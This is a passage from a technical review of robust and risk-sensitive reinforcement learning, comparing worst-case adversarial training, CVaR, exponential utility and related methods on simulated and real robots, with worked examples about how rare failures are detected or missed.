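A worst-case objective does not account for anything outside its set, however common. In Chen and colleagues' version of RARL, the adversary can push the hopper's foot with up to 5 newtons. A torso 10% heavier than the standard 3.53 kg adds about 3.5 newtons of weight, which is within the limit but acts on the torso instead of the foot. One of their test disturbances, a 60-newton push on the torso, is outside the set in both size and location.

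The usual defence is that forces can represent many errors that nobody thought to model. Pinto and colleagues' results partly support this, because their policies coped with changes in mass and friction that never occurred in training. But some errors correspond to very large forces. For example, if a motor command arrives late, the equivalent disturbance is the difference between the old command and the new one, which can be as large as the motor's full range. A designer can enlarge the set of allowed forces to include such cases, but this risks making the policy too cautious.

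### Ignoring probability

Suppose one policy returns 1,000 unless a gust knocks the robot over, in which case it returns 0. Another policy keeps the robot crouching and always returns 100. If the set includes the gust, crouching scores higher under the worst-case objective, whether the gust comes in one episode in ten or one in a million. At one in a million, crouching lowers the average return by about 900 per episode to avoid an average loss of 0.001.

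Ignoring probabilities is useful when nobody knows them, and the linear example above shows that robustness can require little sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice depends on how strong the adversary is. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing its task. The protagonist then has little to learn from. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) write in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. They add that too strong an adversary can even make the policy less robust.

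In practice, designers weaken the adversary. In a car-racing task, Chen and colleagues train the protagonist for 40,000 to 300,000 steps before the adversary starts, and then set a 25% or 50% probability that the adversary applies zero force. The resulting objective mixes the average and the worst case, and the designer has to tune the mixture.

The objective can also take some account of probability. Heger's α-value criterion (1994) optimises the worst outcome after discarding outcomes with a probability below α. This makes the policy less conservative, but with α = 0.01 it would discard policy A's falls, which are the failures at issue here. Other measures keep the rare outcomes but limit their weight. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses an equivalence between a game against a hypothetical adversary and maximising an exponential utility, which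 gives bad returns extra weight. CVaR also corresponds to a worst case against a limited adversary, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) adds risk sensitivity to the adversarial game.

### When every policy has the same worst outcome

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) describes a task in which the worst outcome can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. An agent moves on a 6 × 6 grid, where the 11 cells along the left and bottom edges are error states that end the episode with no reward. Two other cells are goals worth a reward of 1, one close to the error states and the other in the far corner. Each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21.

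Under any policy, an unlucky series of slips can carry the agent into an error state, so the worst possible return is always 0. A policy that steers for the far goal therefore scores the same under a worst-case objective as one that heads straight for the edge. Variance doesn't solve the problem either. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that reaches the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that reaches the goals as fast as possible.

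The objection applies when the adversary controls every random event. If the adversary could choose only the slip probability, say between 0.1 and 0.3, each policy would again have its own worst expected return and the tie would disappear. The objective would still average returns over the slips.

Geibel and Wysotzki instead limit the probability of failure, maximising the return subject to a risk of at most 0.13 from every non-error cell. Their algorithm starts with the lowest-risk policy, then gradually increases a weight ξ on the return until the risk in some cell exceeds the limit. The policy with the highest return has a mean value of 0.46, compared with 0.442 for the safest policy, but it exceeds the limit in two cells. The algorithm's policy, at ξ = 0.64, stays within the limit everywhere.

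If the risk is discounted the same way as the reward, this weighting is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, or about 1.6 here. The designer can therefore choose an acceptable probability of failure and use the algorithm to find the penalty. Policy A would not meet a limit of one failure in 2,000 episodes, regardless of how the reward function scores a fall. The method still needs an accurate estimate of the risk, which is hard to get when failures are that rare.

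### The 2026 comparison

RobustRLlib gives the broadest current comparison of these methods. Chen and colleagues ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds, then tested the frozen policies under 220 disturbed conditions, such as extra friction, wind, distorted actions, and changes of up to 40% in gravity or motor strength. Further tests brought the total to 273 conditions.

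The robust methods did better on average than the standard methods at every level of disturbance. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a good one, their advantage was 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 under the most severe. Part of that advantage came from stronger underlying algorithms. When each method was compared with the same algorithm without its robust component, the gain was 6.6 points for the group that contains RARL and domain randomisation, and 5.5 for the group that contains ATLA, which trains against an adversary that distorts observations.

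Worst-case training didn't always perform best on the disturbances it was designed for. In a separate set of Hopper tests with changed dynamics or delayed actions, SAC with domain randomisation did best among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, even though RARL is also designed for changes in dynamics. A version of ATLA with memory did best under both observation errors and action errors. These rankings don't show the effect of the objective alone, because the methods also differed in their underlying algorithms and training length. RARL used PPO or TRPO, and the benchmark's off-policy methods, such as SAC, generally scored higher on walking tasks. The ATLA methods trained for about 5 million steps, while the other PPO-based methods trained for 2 million.

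The worst-case component was sometimes absent. RAMBO learns from recorded data and trains its model of the environment adversarially against the policy, but its settings for Walker2D give this adversarial training a weight of zero.

None of the methods performed well under several disturbances at once. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method that learns in a simulator and the strongest that learns from recorded data under combined changes in dynamics, actions and timing. Both fell below half their undisturbed scores. On Hopper, late actions alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a delay makes a balancing robot fall rather than just slowing it down.

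Most of these scores measure mean return under a shift rather than rare failure. Each score averages 20 episodes per seed, or 100 episodes in all, and the main comparison also averages over conditions and tasks. A method can therefore be trained on the worst case but evaluated on its average return. If a policy fails in one of every thousand episodes, there is about a 90% chance that no failure will occur in 100 episodes.

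The tests on two more complex robots do count failures. One measures how often a humanoid, the Unitree G1, stays upright for 20 seconds when its actions arrive late. The two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of these episodes. In the other, a robot arm must open a drawer without straining its joints beyond a set budget. PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but never stayed within the budget. SPiDR, which also penalises actions whose safety is uncertain, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

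However, those failures are frequent. Each condition gets 384 episodes (128 for each of three seeds), so a failure with a probability of one in a thousand per episode would go unseen 68% of the time.

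## When does a tail-risk measure show instability that the average hides?

The average gives almost no weight to a very rare fall, a worst-case objective can give it full weight, and tail-risk measures lie between the two. Whether a tail-risk measure shows a rare failure depends on how rare the failure is, what varies between episodes, and whether the reward changes when control goes wrong.

### Three measures of the tail

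The α-quantile, or *value at risk* (VaR), is the return that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest:

VaR_α(G) = min{ z : P(G ≤ z) ≥ α }

CVaR, the mean return within that worst fraction, is also the average of all the quantiles up to α, as Farhi writes it:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the lowest possible return.

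*Exponential utility* uses every episode but gives low returns more weight. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, base it on

U_β(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

A negative β makes the measure averse to risk, and a β close to 0 gives the mean.

Policy A from the start of the report falls in one of every 1,000 episodes and returns 0, and it returns 1,000 in the rest, while policy B always returns 985. Falls make up a tenth of A's worst 1% of episodes, so its CVaR at 1% is 900.

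| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 999 | 985 | A |
| 5% quantile | 1,000 | 985 | A |
| CVaR at 10% | 990 | 985 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | 980 | 985 | B |
| CVaR at 1% | 900 | 985 | B |
| CVaR at 0.1% | 0 | 985 | B |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.001 | 998 | 985 | A |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 686 | 985 | B |

A's 5% quantile is even higher than its mean, because the quantile depends on where the worst 5% of returns ends and not on how bad those returns are. Rockafellar and Uryasev note in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that a financial portfolio with a low CVaR of losses must also have a low VaR. Likewise, a policy with a high CVaR of returns has a quantile at least as high, but a high quantile doesn't guarantee a high CVaR, as A shows.

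The CVaR ranking depends on the level α. If a failure has a probability p below α and reduces the return by L, it lowers the mean by pL and CVaR by pL/α. A's falls therefore lower its mean by 1 point, its CVaR at 5% by 20 and its CVaR at 1% by 100. B ranks first at every level below about 6.7%. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) gives the usual range as 0 to 10%, so two evaluators using levels in that range could disagree about which policy is better.

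A very low level, by contrast, can fail to distinguish policies that fall rarely from those that fall often. At 0.1%, policy A scores 0, but so does a policy that falls in half of its episodes. Reporting CVaR at several levels is therefore safer.

With exponential utility, B ranks first once β is below about −0.0042. This threshold depends on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying β by ten. The CVaR level doesn't need to change when rewards are rescaled. For small β, Noorani and colleagues approximate the utility by the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A's variance is 999, so at β = −0.001 the approximation gives 998.5, close to the exact 998.3. At β = −0.01 it gives 994 instead of 686, which would wrongly rank A first.

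The common definition of CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the quantile also fails on A. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, point out that this definition is correct if the quantile value itself has zero probability. A's 5% quantile is 1,000, and every episode returns 1,000 or less, so the definition averages all of them and gives 999. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers distributions in which single values have positive probability. A program can avoid the error by sorting the returns and averaging exactly the lowest fraction α.

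### CVaR as a mean under an adversary

CVaR has an equivalent definition, its *dual form*, that links it to worst-case objectives. An adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight ξ of at most 1/α, keeping the total probability at 1. CVaR is the lowest mean return the adversary can produce:

CVaR_α(G) = min E[ξG], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

At α = 1%, the adversary can multiply the probability of A's fall by 100, from 0.1% to 10%. The remaining 90% of the probability stays on returns of 1,000, so the mean is 900, as in the table. A 1% CVaR of 900 therefore also means that A's mean return on the real machine is at least 900 if falls are at most 100 times as common there as in the simulator and nothing else changes.

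Chow and colleagues proved a version of this for adversaries that act during an episode. The adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor, and the product of the factors along any trajectory can't exceed 1/α. At α = 1%, the adversary could make one slip 100 times as likely, make two successive slips ten times as likely each, or raise the probabilities of all 1,000 transitions in a trajectory by about 0.46% each. This adversary is much weaker than one that can choose the worst disturbance at every step. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training method on the same dual form.

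The adversary for exponential utility can change the distribution without a fixed limit, but it incurs a penalty of 1/|β| times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the original. Its best choice against A raises the probability of a fall from 0.1% to only 0.27% at β = −0.001, but to 96% at β = −0.01, which explains why A's score drops so sharply.

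Noorani and colleagues use this relation to bound the probability of a bad episode when the environment changes. Suppose that the KL divergence between trajectories in the original and changed environments is at most 0.1. With β = −0.004, the bound says that A falls in at most 3.8% of episodes. (They state the theorem for optimal policies, but the proof works for any policy.)

Neither adversary can create an impossible outcome, because each only multiplies existing probabilities. If the simulator never produces a slipping wheel, the probability of one stays at zero.

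### From exponential utility to H-infinity control

In linear control, exponential utility also gives a worst-case guarantee. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that the optimal risk-sensitive controller is the one that maximises a certain entropy integral among all controllers that satisfy an H-infinity bound. This entropy is different from the action entropy in SAC.

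Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H_2 Linear Control with H_∞ Robustness Guarantee*, use the cost version of exponential utility. With κ for the degree of risk aversion (κ = −2β), it is

J = lim (T→∞) (1/T) (2/κ) log E[ exp( (κ/2) Σₜ cₜ ) ]

where cₜ is the quadratic cost at step t. A result they take from Glover and Doyle is that J is finite only if the loop is stable and amplifies every disturbance by less than 1/√κ.

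A rough calculation explains this limit. With Gaussian noise, the probability density of a disturbance sequence w falls as exp(−|w|²/2), where |w|² is its sum of squares. If the loop can amplify disturbances by up to a factor of N, the worst cost is N²|w|², and the exponential in J weights the disturbance by exp(κN²|w|²/2). The density falls faster than this weight grows only if κN² is below 1.

For the earlier loop x′ = ρx + w with cost x², N is 1/(1 − ρ), so at κ = 0.001, J is finite only if ρ is below 0.968. A loop with ρ = 0.99 is stable and has a finite mean cost, but its J is infinite because ρ is too close to 1. If J is finite, an error of up to 0.032 in ρ won't make the loop unstable.

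However, J can give little warning near the limit. As ρ rises towards 0.968, J climbs only to about 32 and then jumps to infinity, whereas the ordinary LQR cost grows without bound as a loop approaches instability. Zhang, Hu and Başar show that this difference makes training harder in general, because a step that lowers J can still move the controller past the limit.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) describes the corresponding game, in which an adversary replaces the random noise and is penalised 1/κ per unit of squared disturbance. The best controller in this game also minimises J, so the equilibrium gain of −5.50 in the earlier game with a penalty of 2.07 is also the best risk-sensitive gain at κ ≈ 0.48. Above a certain level of risk aversion, no controller gives a finite J.

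*Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that exponential utility, unlike H-infinity control, assumes a probability model for the noise and a degree of risk aversion. As with domain randomisation, the objective can no longer become infinite when returns are bounded, so a robot whose return is always between 0 and 1,000 has a finite exponential utility however badly it behaves.

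### Failures far rarer than the level

If policy A fell once in a million episodes, its CVaR would be 999.98 at the 5% level and 999.9 at the 1% level. B would rank first only at levels below about 0.0067%.

The CVaR level α should be based on the failure rate that matters. A failure that occurs with probability p and reduces an episode's return by L lowers CVaR by at least D only if α is at most pL/D. Estimating CVaR at a low α requires a lot of data. At α = 0.0067%, for example, fewer than seven of 100,000 episodes fall in the tail.

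Exponential utility needs a smaller adjustment. B ranks above the one-in-a-million version of A once β is below about −0.012, only three times as far from zero as before. But the failure is no easier to find, because if a sample contains no falls, A's estimated utility is 1,000 at every β.

### Sources of failure that the episodes do not vary

When nothing varies between episodes, the mean, every quantile, CVaR at every level and exponential utility at every β are equal, even if the loop is chaotic.

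The remedy is to vary the source of the failure. In the toy system with θ = 1.1, drawing the starting state uniformly from within one millionth of 0 raises the mean discounted cost from 0 to about 23 and the mean of the worst 5% of costs to about 26. The average then shows the instability almost as clearly as the tail does.

Physical parameters can cause the same problem. Noorani and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary actor-critic policy to balance a pole of length 0.5, and its performance dropped substantially when they tested it with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. CVaR over episodes with the original pole would not have included these failures, so they computed CVaR with the model parameters changed.

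CVaR also depends on when the evaluator averages the returns. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) studies policies that have to adapt to different tasks, such as driving on different roads. It averages the returns within each task, then takes CVaR over tasks. Suppose that policy A falls in one episode in a thousand on every road. Its mean return is 999 on each road, so its CVaR over roads is also 999 at every level. Another policy that always falls on 0.1% of roads and never on the others has a CVaR over roads of 900 at the 1% level. If the evaluator pools all the episodes instead, both policies have a CVaR of 900 at the 1% level.

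Pooling is therefore the safer choice when failures could come from either source. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) pools uncertainty about the model with randomness in the transitions. Each episode draws a possible model of the environment and random transitions within it, and CVaR applies to the combined distribution. The adversary in the dual form can then make both unfavourable models and unlucky transitions more likely.

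To detect sensitivity to parameter changes, the evaluator has to vary the policy itself, as Rahn and colleagues did when they computed CVaR over post-update returns.

### Behaviour that the reward does not register

A tail measure can't show a problem that leaves the return unchanged. The chaos in the cart-pole policies described earlier may be harmless, but other problems missed in this way can cause damage. The robot arm in the 2026 benchmark was straining its joints, which no statistic based only on whether the drawer opened would show.

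Discounting can also hide falls from a tail measure, as it hid slow growth in the toy system. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall. With γ = 0.99, even if every episode ended in a fall at step 500, CVaR at every level would be 99.3 out of a possible 100.

An evaluator can fix the discounting problem by computing the tail from undiscounted returns over a long enough episode. For other kinds of damage, the evaluator can record a separate safety cost, such as joint strain or time spent close to tipping over, and measure its tail. Théate and Ernst describe Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that uses this idea in training. It estimates the distribution of accumulated safety costs and constrains their CVaR.

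### Critics that predict a distribution

Whereas an ordinary critic predicts only a mean return, a *distributional critic* predicts the whole return distribution Z(s, a), which it learns from the relation

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′)

where R is the next reward, S′ the next state and A′ the next action. Théate and Ernst read VaR and CVaR directly from the predicted distribution, which gives a risk estimate for each action in each state. They then rate actions by a weighted average of the mean and a tail measure. With equal weights and CVaR at 5%, policy A would score 989.5 and still rank above B.

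The critic also needs enough resolution to represent the tail. QRDQN, a common algorithm, represents the distribution by a fixed number of quantiles. With 201 quantiles, the lowest is at a level of about 0.25%. Policy A's return at that level is 1,000, so a perfectly trained critic would predict 1,000 for all 201 quantiles. It would need more than 500 quantiles for the lowest one to reflect the falls.

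### Return distributions in chaotic systems

In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) asked whether predicting a distribution of returns makes learning easier when the dynamics are chaotic. They compared QRDQN, with 201 quantiles, to PPO and to DQN, which is similar to QRDQN but predicts only the mean. They trained each algorithm with six random seeds on four tasks.

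Two of the tasks were to stabilise a chaotic system, the one-dimensional logistic map or the two-dimensional Ikeda map. In the logistic map, the state follows

x′ = (3.8 + a) x (1 − x)

The policy chose a between −0.1 and 0.1 and tried to hold x at 0.737. When a is 0, nearby states move away from this point. In the other two tasks, a swimmer too weak to head straight for its goal had to use the currents of a chaotic flow. One task used the two-dimensional Double Gyre and the other used the three-dimensional ABC flow. The policy could remove the chaos in the maps but not in the flows.

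QRDQN gave only marginal or inconsistent improvements over DQN on the maps. On the Double Gyre, it was unstable at first but eventually found a good policy with little variation between seeds. It also improved on DQN in the ABC flow, but its return stayed below PPO's. PPO took about a fifth as long to converge on every task and had the highest returns on all but the logistic map, even though its critic predicts only a mean.

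The clearest benefit was in the training signal. DQN's prediction errors spiked sharply between neighbouring states, while QRDQN's varied more smoothly. Rudd-Jones and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can increase the Wasserstein distance between the distributions that follow two nearby states, and let γ be the discount factor. If γK is below 1, the return distributions from nearby states are also close.

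This condition may hold less often than the paper suggests. The paper argues that noise, which it describes as common in practice, can make K much smaller than the rate at which individual trajectories separate. But if the noise is simply added to the next state, the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions is still the distance between their centres. In the logistic map with a = 0, states near the target separate by a factor of 1.8 per step, so K is at least 1.8 with or without such noise, and the condition fails. Noise may still blur the differences over many steps, but the theorem relies on a single step. The paper says that the guarantee also fails for fully observed deterministic chaos and near boundaries where two almost identical states lead to different long-run behaviour.

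Even where the theorem applies, a small Wasserstein distance can hide a rare failure. Policy A's return distribution is only 1 point from that of a policy that always returns 1,000, because 0.1% of the probability has to move by 1,000, yet their CVaRs at 1% differ by 100. Two neighbouring states could therefore have very similar return distributions by this measure, even if the policy sometimes falls from one and never from the other.

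The study's results show why a narrow return distribution is weak evidence of stability. In the Double Gyre, most trajectories collect similar penalties before they reach the goal or fail, so the return distributions from nearby states differ very little despite the chaotic flow. A wide distribution doesn't prove chaos either, because strong random noise can spread the returns of a control loop that damps every disturbance. The study didn't test whether return distributions can detect instability, since it reports no CVaR, failure rates or Lyapunov exponents for the trained policies.

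On the logistic map, QRDQN predicted return distributions with several peaks in some states. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret these as states from which trajectories can follow different regimes. The map's equation contains no noise, so under a fixed deterministic policy each exact state has only one true return. The peaks may therefore come from the network blending states that it can't distinguish. If so, sensitivity to the starting state appears as a spread in the predicted returns, and the peaks, like a sudden drop in entropy, could be used to choose states for extra tests.

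## Does training on tail risk remove rare failures?

Training on CVaR changes a policy to raise the mean return of its worst episodes. This has made policies safer in several simulated tasks and on some real machines, but it can respond only to failures that training samples or predicts. Most experiments report CVaR at a moderate level or count common failures rather than rare ones.

### The CVaR policy gradient

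An ordinary policy gradient algorithm runs a batch of episodes and makes the actions from high-return episodes more likely. Tamar and colleagues adapted it to CVaR in 2015, and Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the resulting algorithm. It repeats four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort their returns and find the α-quantile of the batch, q̂.
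3. Discard every episode with a return above q̂.
4. Change the parameters θ so that the actions in the remaining episodes become less likely, in proportion to how far each return is below q̂.

The estimated gradient is

(1/αN) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q̂) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where i runs over the remaining episodes and Rᵢ is the return of episode i. The factor Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive, so the update steers away from bad episodes and never directly reinforces a good one.

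Training on tail risk wastes most of the data. Greenberg and colleagues use batches of 400 episodes, so the algorithm learns from 20 of them at α = 5% and only four at α = 1%.

Rare failures make this worse. Suppose training has reached policy A from the start of the report, which falls once in 1,000 episodes. A batch of 400 contains no fall 67% of the time. Every return is then 1,000, q̂ is 1,000, and the CVaR gradient is zero. If the batch contains one fall, the whole update depends on that episode. Lowering α from 5% to 1% makes the update five times larger, but it doesn't make the update more accurate or falls more common.

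### Blindness to success

The second drawback is that the algorithm never learns from its best episodes. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze.

An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. If the agent crosses when the guard is present, it loses a random number of additional points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent therefore loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard per crossing, but about 76 in the worst 5% of crossings. The short path has the highest mean return, while a longer path around the zone has the highest CVaR at 5%.

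The CVaR policy gradient failed to learn the long path. In most training steps, the worst 5% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, so they all returned −32 and the gradient was zero. At times the agent took the long path in up to half of a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%.

Greenberg and colleagues call such a run of identical returns at the bottom of the distribution a *tail barrier*. If it covers a fraction β of episodes, with β larger than α, the probability of getting past it within n updates is at most

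n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With β = 25%, α = 5% and batches of 400, the chance of escape within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because it requires a lucky error in estimating the quantile, and larger batches estimate the quantile more accurately.

Detecting a rare failure requires a low α, but a low α wastes more data and makes a barrier wider than α more likely.

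### Separating bad luck from bad decisions

A low return in the maze can come from bad luck, such as meeting the guard, or from bad decisions, such as wandering. Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR, trains the policy on more unlucky episodes while still letting it learn from good decisions. It does this by adding two components to the CVaR policy gradient.

The first is a schedule for the risk level α, which starts at 100% (the ordinary mean) and falls steadily to its target over the first 80% of the run. In the maze, with 250 updates and a target of 5%, α is still 52.5% after 100 updates.

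The other component is a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common. It shifts the distribution of conditions towards those that produced low returns, for example by raising the guard's probability. It draws 80% of each batch from the shifted distribution and the rest from the original. To correct for the shift, the program weights each episode by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. If the sampler raises the guard's probability from 20% to 60% and leaves the fees alone, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 1/3 and an episode without one gets a weight of 2.

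CeSoR needed both its sampler and its schedule to learn the long path. Training with only the sampler still failed to learn from successful episodes, and training with only the schedule produced a policy that took the short path.

The sampler is the more useful component against rare failures. If it made a one-in-a-thousand hazard occur in 10% of episodes, a typical batch would contain dozens of examples. The correct weight for those episodes would then be 1/100, but the program limits weights to between 1/5 and 5. The hazard would therefore count 20 times as much as it should, though this error at least favours caution.

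The sampler works only if the engineer can control the relevant conditions and a few adjustable parameters can separate the dangerous ones from the safe ones. In the chaotic control loops described earlier, bad starting states can lie right beside good ones. Shifting the distribution of starting states would then make both more common.

The driving game is the closest of Greenberg and colleagues' tests to a rare failure. The agent follows an erratic driver who chooses a new action 20 times per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so hard braking occurs in about 3.9% of episodes. CeSoR, trained at α = 1%, reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines. It also avoided the rare accidents that occurred with ordinary policy gradient training. Training with the standard CVaR policy gradient gave a worse CVaR than training on the mean.

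This is good evidence that tail-risk training can prevent an infrequent accident. But a hard brake in one episode in 25 is about 40 times as common as policy A's falls, and the sampler could directly control the leading driver's behaviour in the simulator.

In a third task, the agent chose how many computer servers to run under occasional surges in demand. CeSoR kept five running and added more when needed, while the standard CVaR policy gradient always ran eight. Tail-risk training can evidently produce needless caution when it can't learn from episodes where fewer servers were enough.

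### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but replace any return R above a cap C with C, so the objective becomes the mean of min(R, C). An episode whose return exceeds the cap gets no extra credit, but the algorithm can still learn from it.

They prove that this objective, the mean return with each episode capped at C, has the same best policy as CVaR if C is the α-quantile of that policy's returns. The proof splits the capped mean into two parts. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times the highest achievable CVaR, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)C. The policy with the highest CVaR reaches both limits.

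When failures are rare, the cap has to be accurate. At α = 5%, policy B has a higher CVaR than policy A (985 against 980), and B's 5% quantile is 985. With a cap of 985, the capped means are 984 for A and 985 for B, so B ranks first, but with any cap above about 986, A ranks first.

Nobody knows the best policy's quantile in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves the cap towards the current policy's quantile. If the current policy is A, that quantile is 1,000. No return exceeds 1,000, so the cap has no effect and the algorithm trains on the mean return.

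Mead and colleagues also set a minimum cap to prevent the gradient from vanishing, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In two versions of the guarded maze, this low minimum led to the long path, whereas higher minimums tended to produce the short one. But on a simulated lunar lander, the low minimum gave inconsistent results, so they had to base the minimum on a policy trained for the mean, which took another 400,000 steps.

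The continuous version of the maze was harder than the original because the step penalty was no longer limited to 32 points. All six Return Capping runs found the long path at α = 5%. Of six runs with CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO only to the worst episodes, two found the long path, one found the short path and three never learned to reach the target. None of the runs with the original CVaR policy gradient reached the target.

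On a road-navigation task, Return Capping and CVaR-PPO performed about equally well, but only when two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs were excluded. Mead and colleagues left those runs out of the main plot because the policies hadn't learned to reach the goal, and they report the full results in an appendix.

Return Capping therefore seems to make tail-risk training more reliable, but these tests provide little evidence about rare failures because they report CVaR at 5% or 20% and the hazards are common. The guard in the continuous maze is present in one episode in five, and bets in a gambling task lose 20% of the time.

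### A racing car that learned outdoors

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) counted failures directly. The study trained a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive fast over rough ground. The policy maximised CVaR at 10%, which the paper writes as 0.9, and the program raised the car's speed limit as its predictions became less uncertain.

RACER computes CVaR from the predictions of an ensemble of distributional critics instead of a batch of completed episodes, so CVaR can fall even when only some critics predict a crash. Suppose one of five critics predicts a 50% chance of a crash with a return of 0 and a 50% chance of a return of 1,000, while the other four predict a return of 1,000 with certainty. The combined distribution has a 10% chance of a crash, so its mean is 900 but its CVaR at 10% is 0. Just before the failure in one simulated rollover, only one critic had predicted the danger, and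 CVaR dropped sharply while the mean stayed high.

On the real car, RACER had two failures during training, compared with four for SAC. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres per second, while two of SAC's did. RACER's final lap time was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9 for SAC. The failure counts are too small to rule out chance, but the simulations gave a similar result. The table gives the mean number of failures during 250,000 training steps, over five runs.

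| Simulated task | SAC | RACER | RACER without uncertainty estimates | RACER without adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, flat ground | 287 | 69 | 122 | 108 |
| Driving, bumpy ground | 363 | 100 | 165 | 152 |
| Cheetah that must stay upright | 152 | 11 | 23 | 26 |

RACER also reached a higher final speed than SAC on all three tasks. The two ablations in the last columns still failed less often than SAC, so the improvement didn't depend on either component alone.

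These counts include the mistakes of an untrained policy, so they don't give the failure rate of the finished one. Stachowicz and Levine say that the method does not eliminate all failures and was not meant to. They also found that performance dropped dramatically when training considered only the worst 5% of predicted returns or less, the levels at which a rare failure would carry more weight.

### A four-legged robot

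In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) maximise the mean return subject to a minimum CVaR, which they raise as the policy improves. This lets the policy learn from its successes as well.

Constraining CVaR at level α to be at least zero guarantees that the return is negative in at most a fraction α of episodes. At α = 25%, a robot could therefore satisfy the constraint and still fail in almost a quarter of its episodes.

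At that level, Zeng and Dixit ran five methods ten times each in simulation: their own, PPO, a simpler version of their method called CPPO, Return Capping, and an algorithm with a distributional critic. Their method improved slowly at first but eventually matched PPO's mean return, while CPPO was unstable. The two methods that maximise CVaR directly tended to learn less from successful episodes. This comparison covers only mean return under training conditions, so it doesn't show which method had the best tail returns or the fewest falls.

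They then tested their method at five levels of α, along with PPO, in eight conditions absent from training. When velocity readings drifted or commands were delayed, the policy trained at α = 5% had nearly twice the mean and CVaR of PPO. In their summary, they report this advantage for unseen environments generally, but their detailed results support it in only those two conditions. PPO did best on a slope and when the motor gains varied.

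The tests on a real robot, a Unitree Go2, do report success rates:

| Test | α = 5% | α = 25% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden soft cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy in each test, but most of their percentages below 100% are impossible with 15 trials. Even with 20 trials, the difference between 85% and 55% could be due to chance. The failures they observed are also frequent rather than rare, and a policy that passes every trial on flat ground could still fall once in a hundred trials.

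The α = 5% policy was more cautious, which partly replaced falls with stalls. It took shorter steps and failed to climb the ramp about 30% of the time. An operator would usually prefer a robot that stalls to one that falls, but a success rate counts both as failures.

Zeng and Dixit also used a *multi-armed bandit* to choose between the three policies while the robot was walking. This program tries each policy and increasingly uses the one with the highest average reward. On the turf, it stopped using the α = 5% policy because that policy earned less reward per second, even though it had the highest success rate. Choosing by average reward can therefore undo the benefit of training on the tail. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selection rule does not account for this risk.

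### Training on the hardest simulators

Tail-risk training can also be combined with domain randomisation by concentrating training on the simulators where the policy does worst. Finding them normally requires running the policy in many simulators and discarding most of the results. Wen, Tao and colleagues instead train a network to predict which tasks will be hardest (*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, 2026). A task here is a simulator with particular physical parameters or a particular goal.

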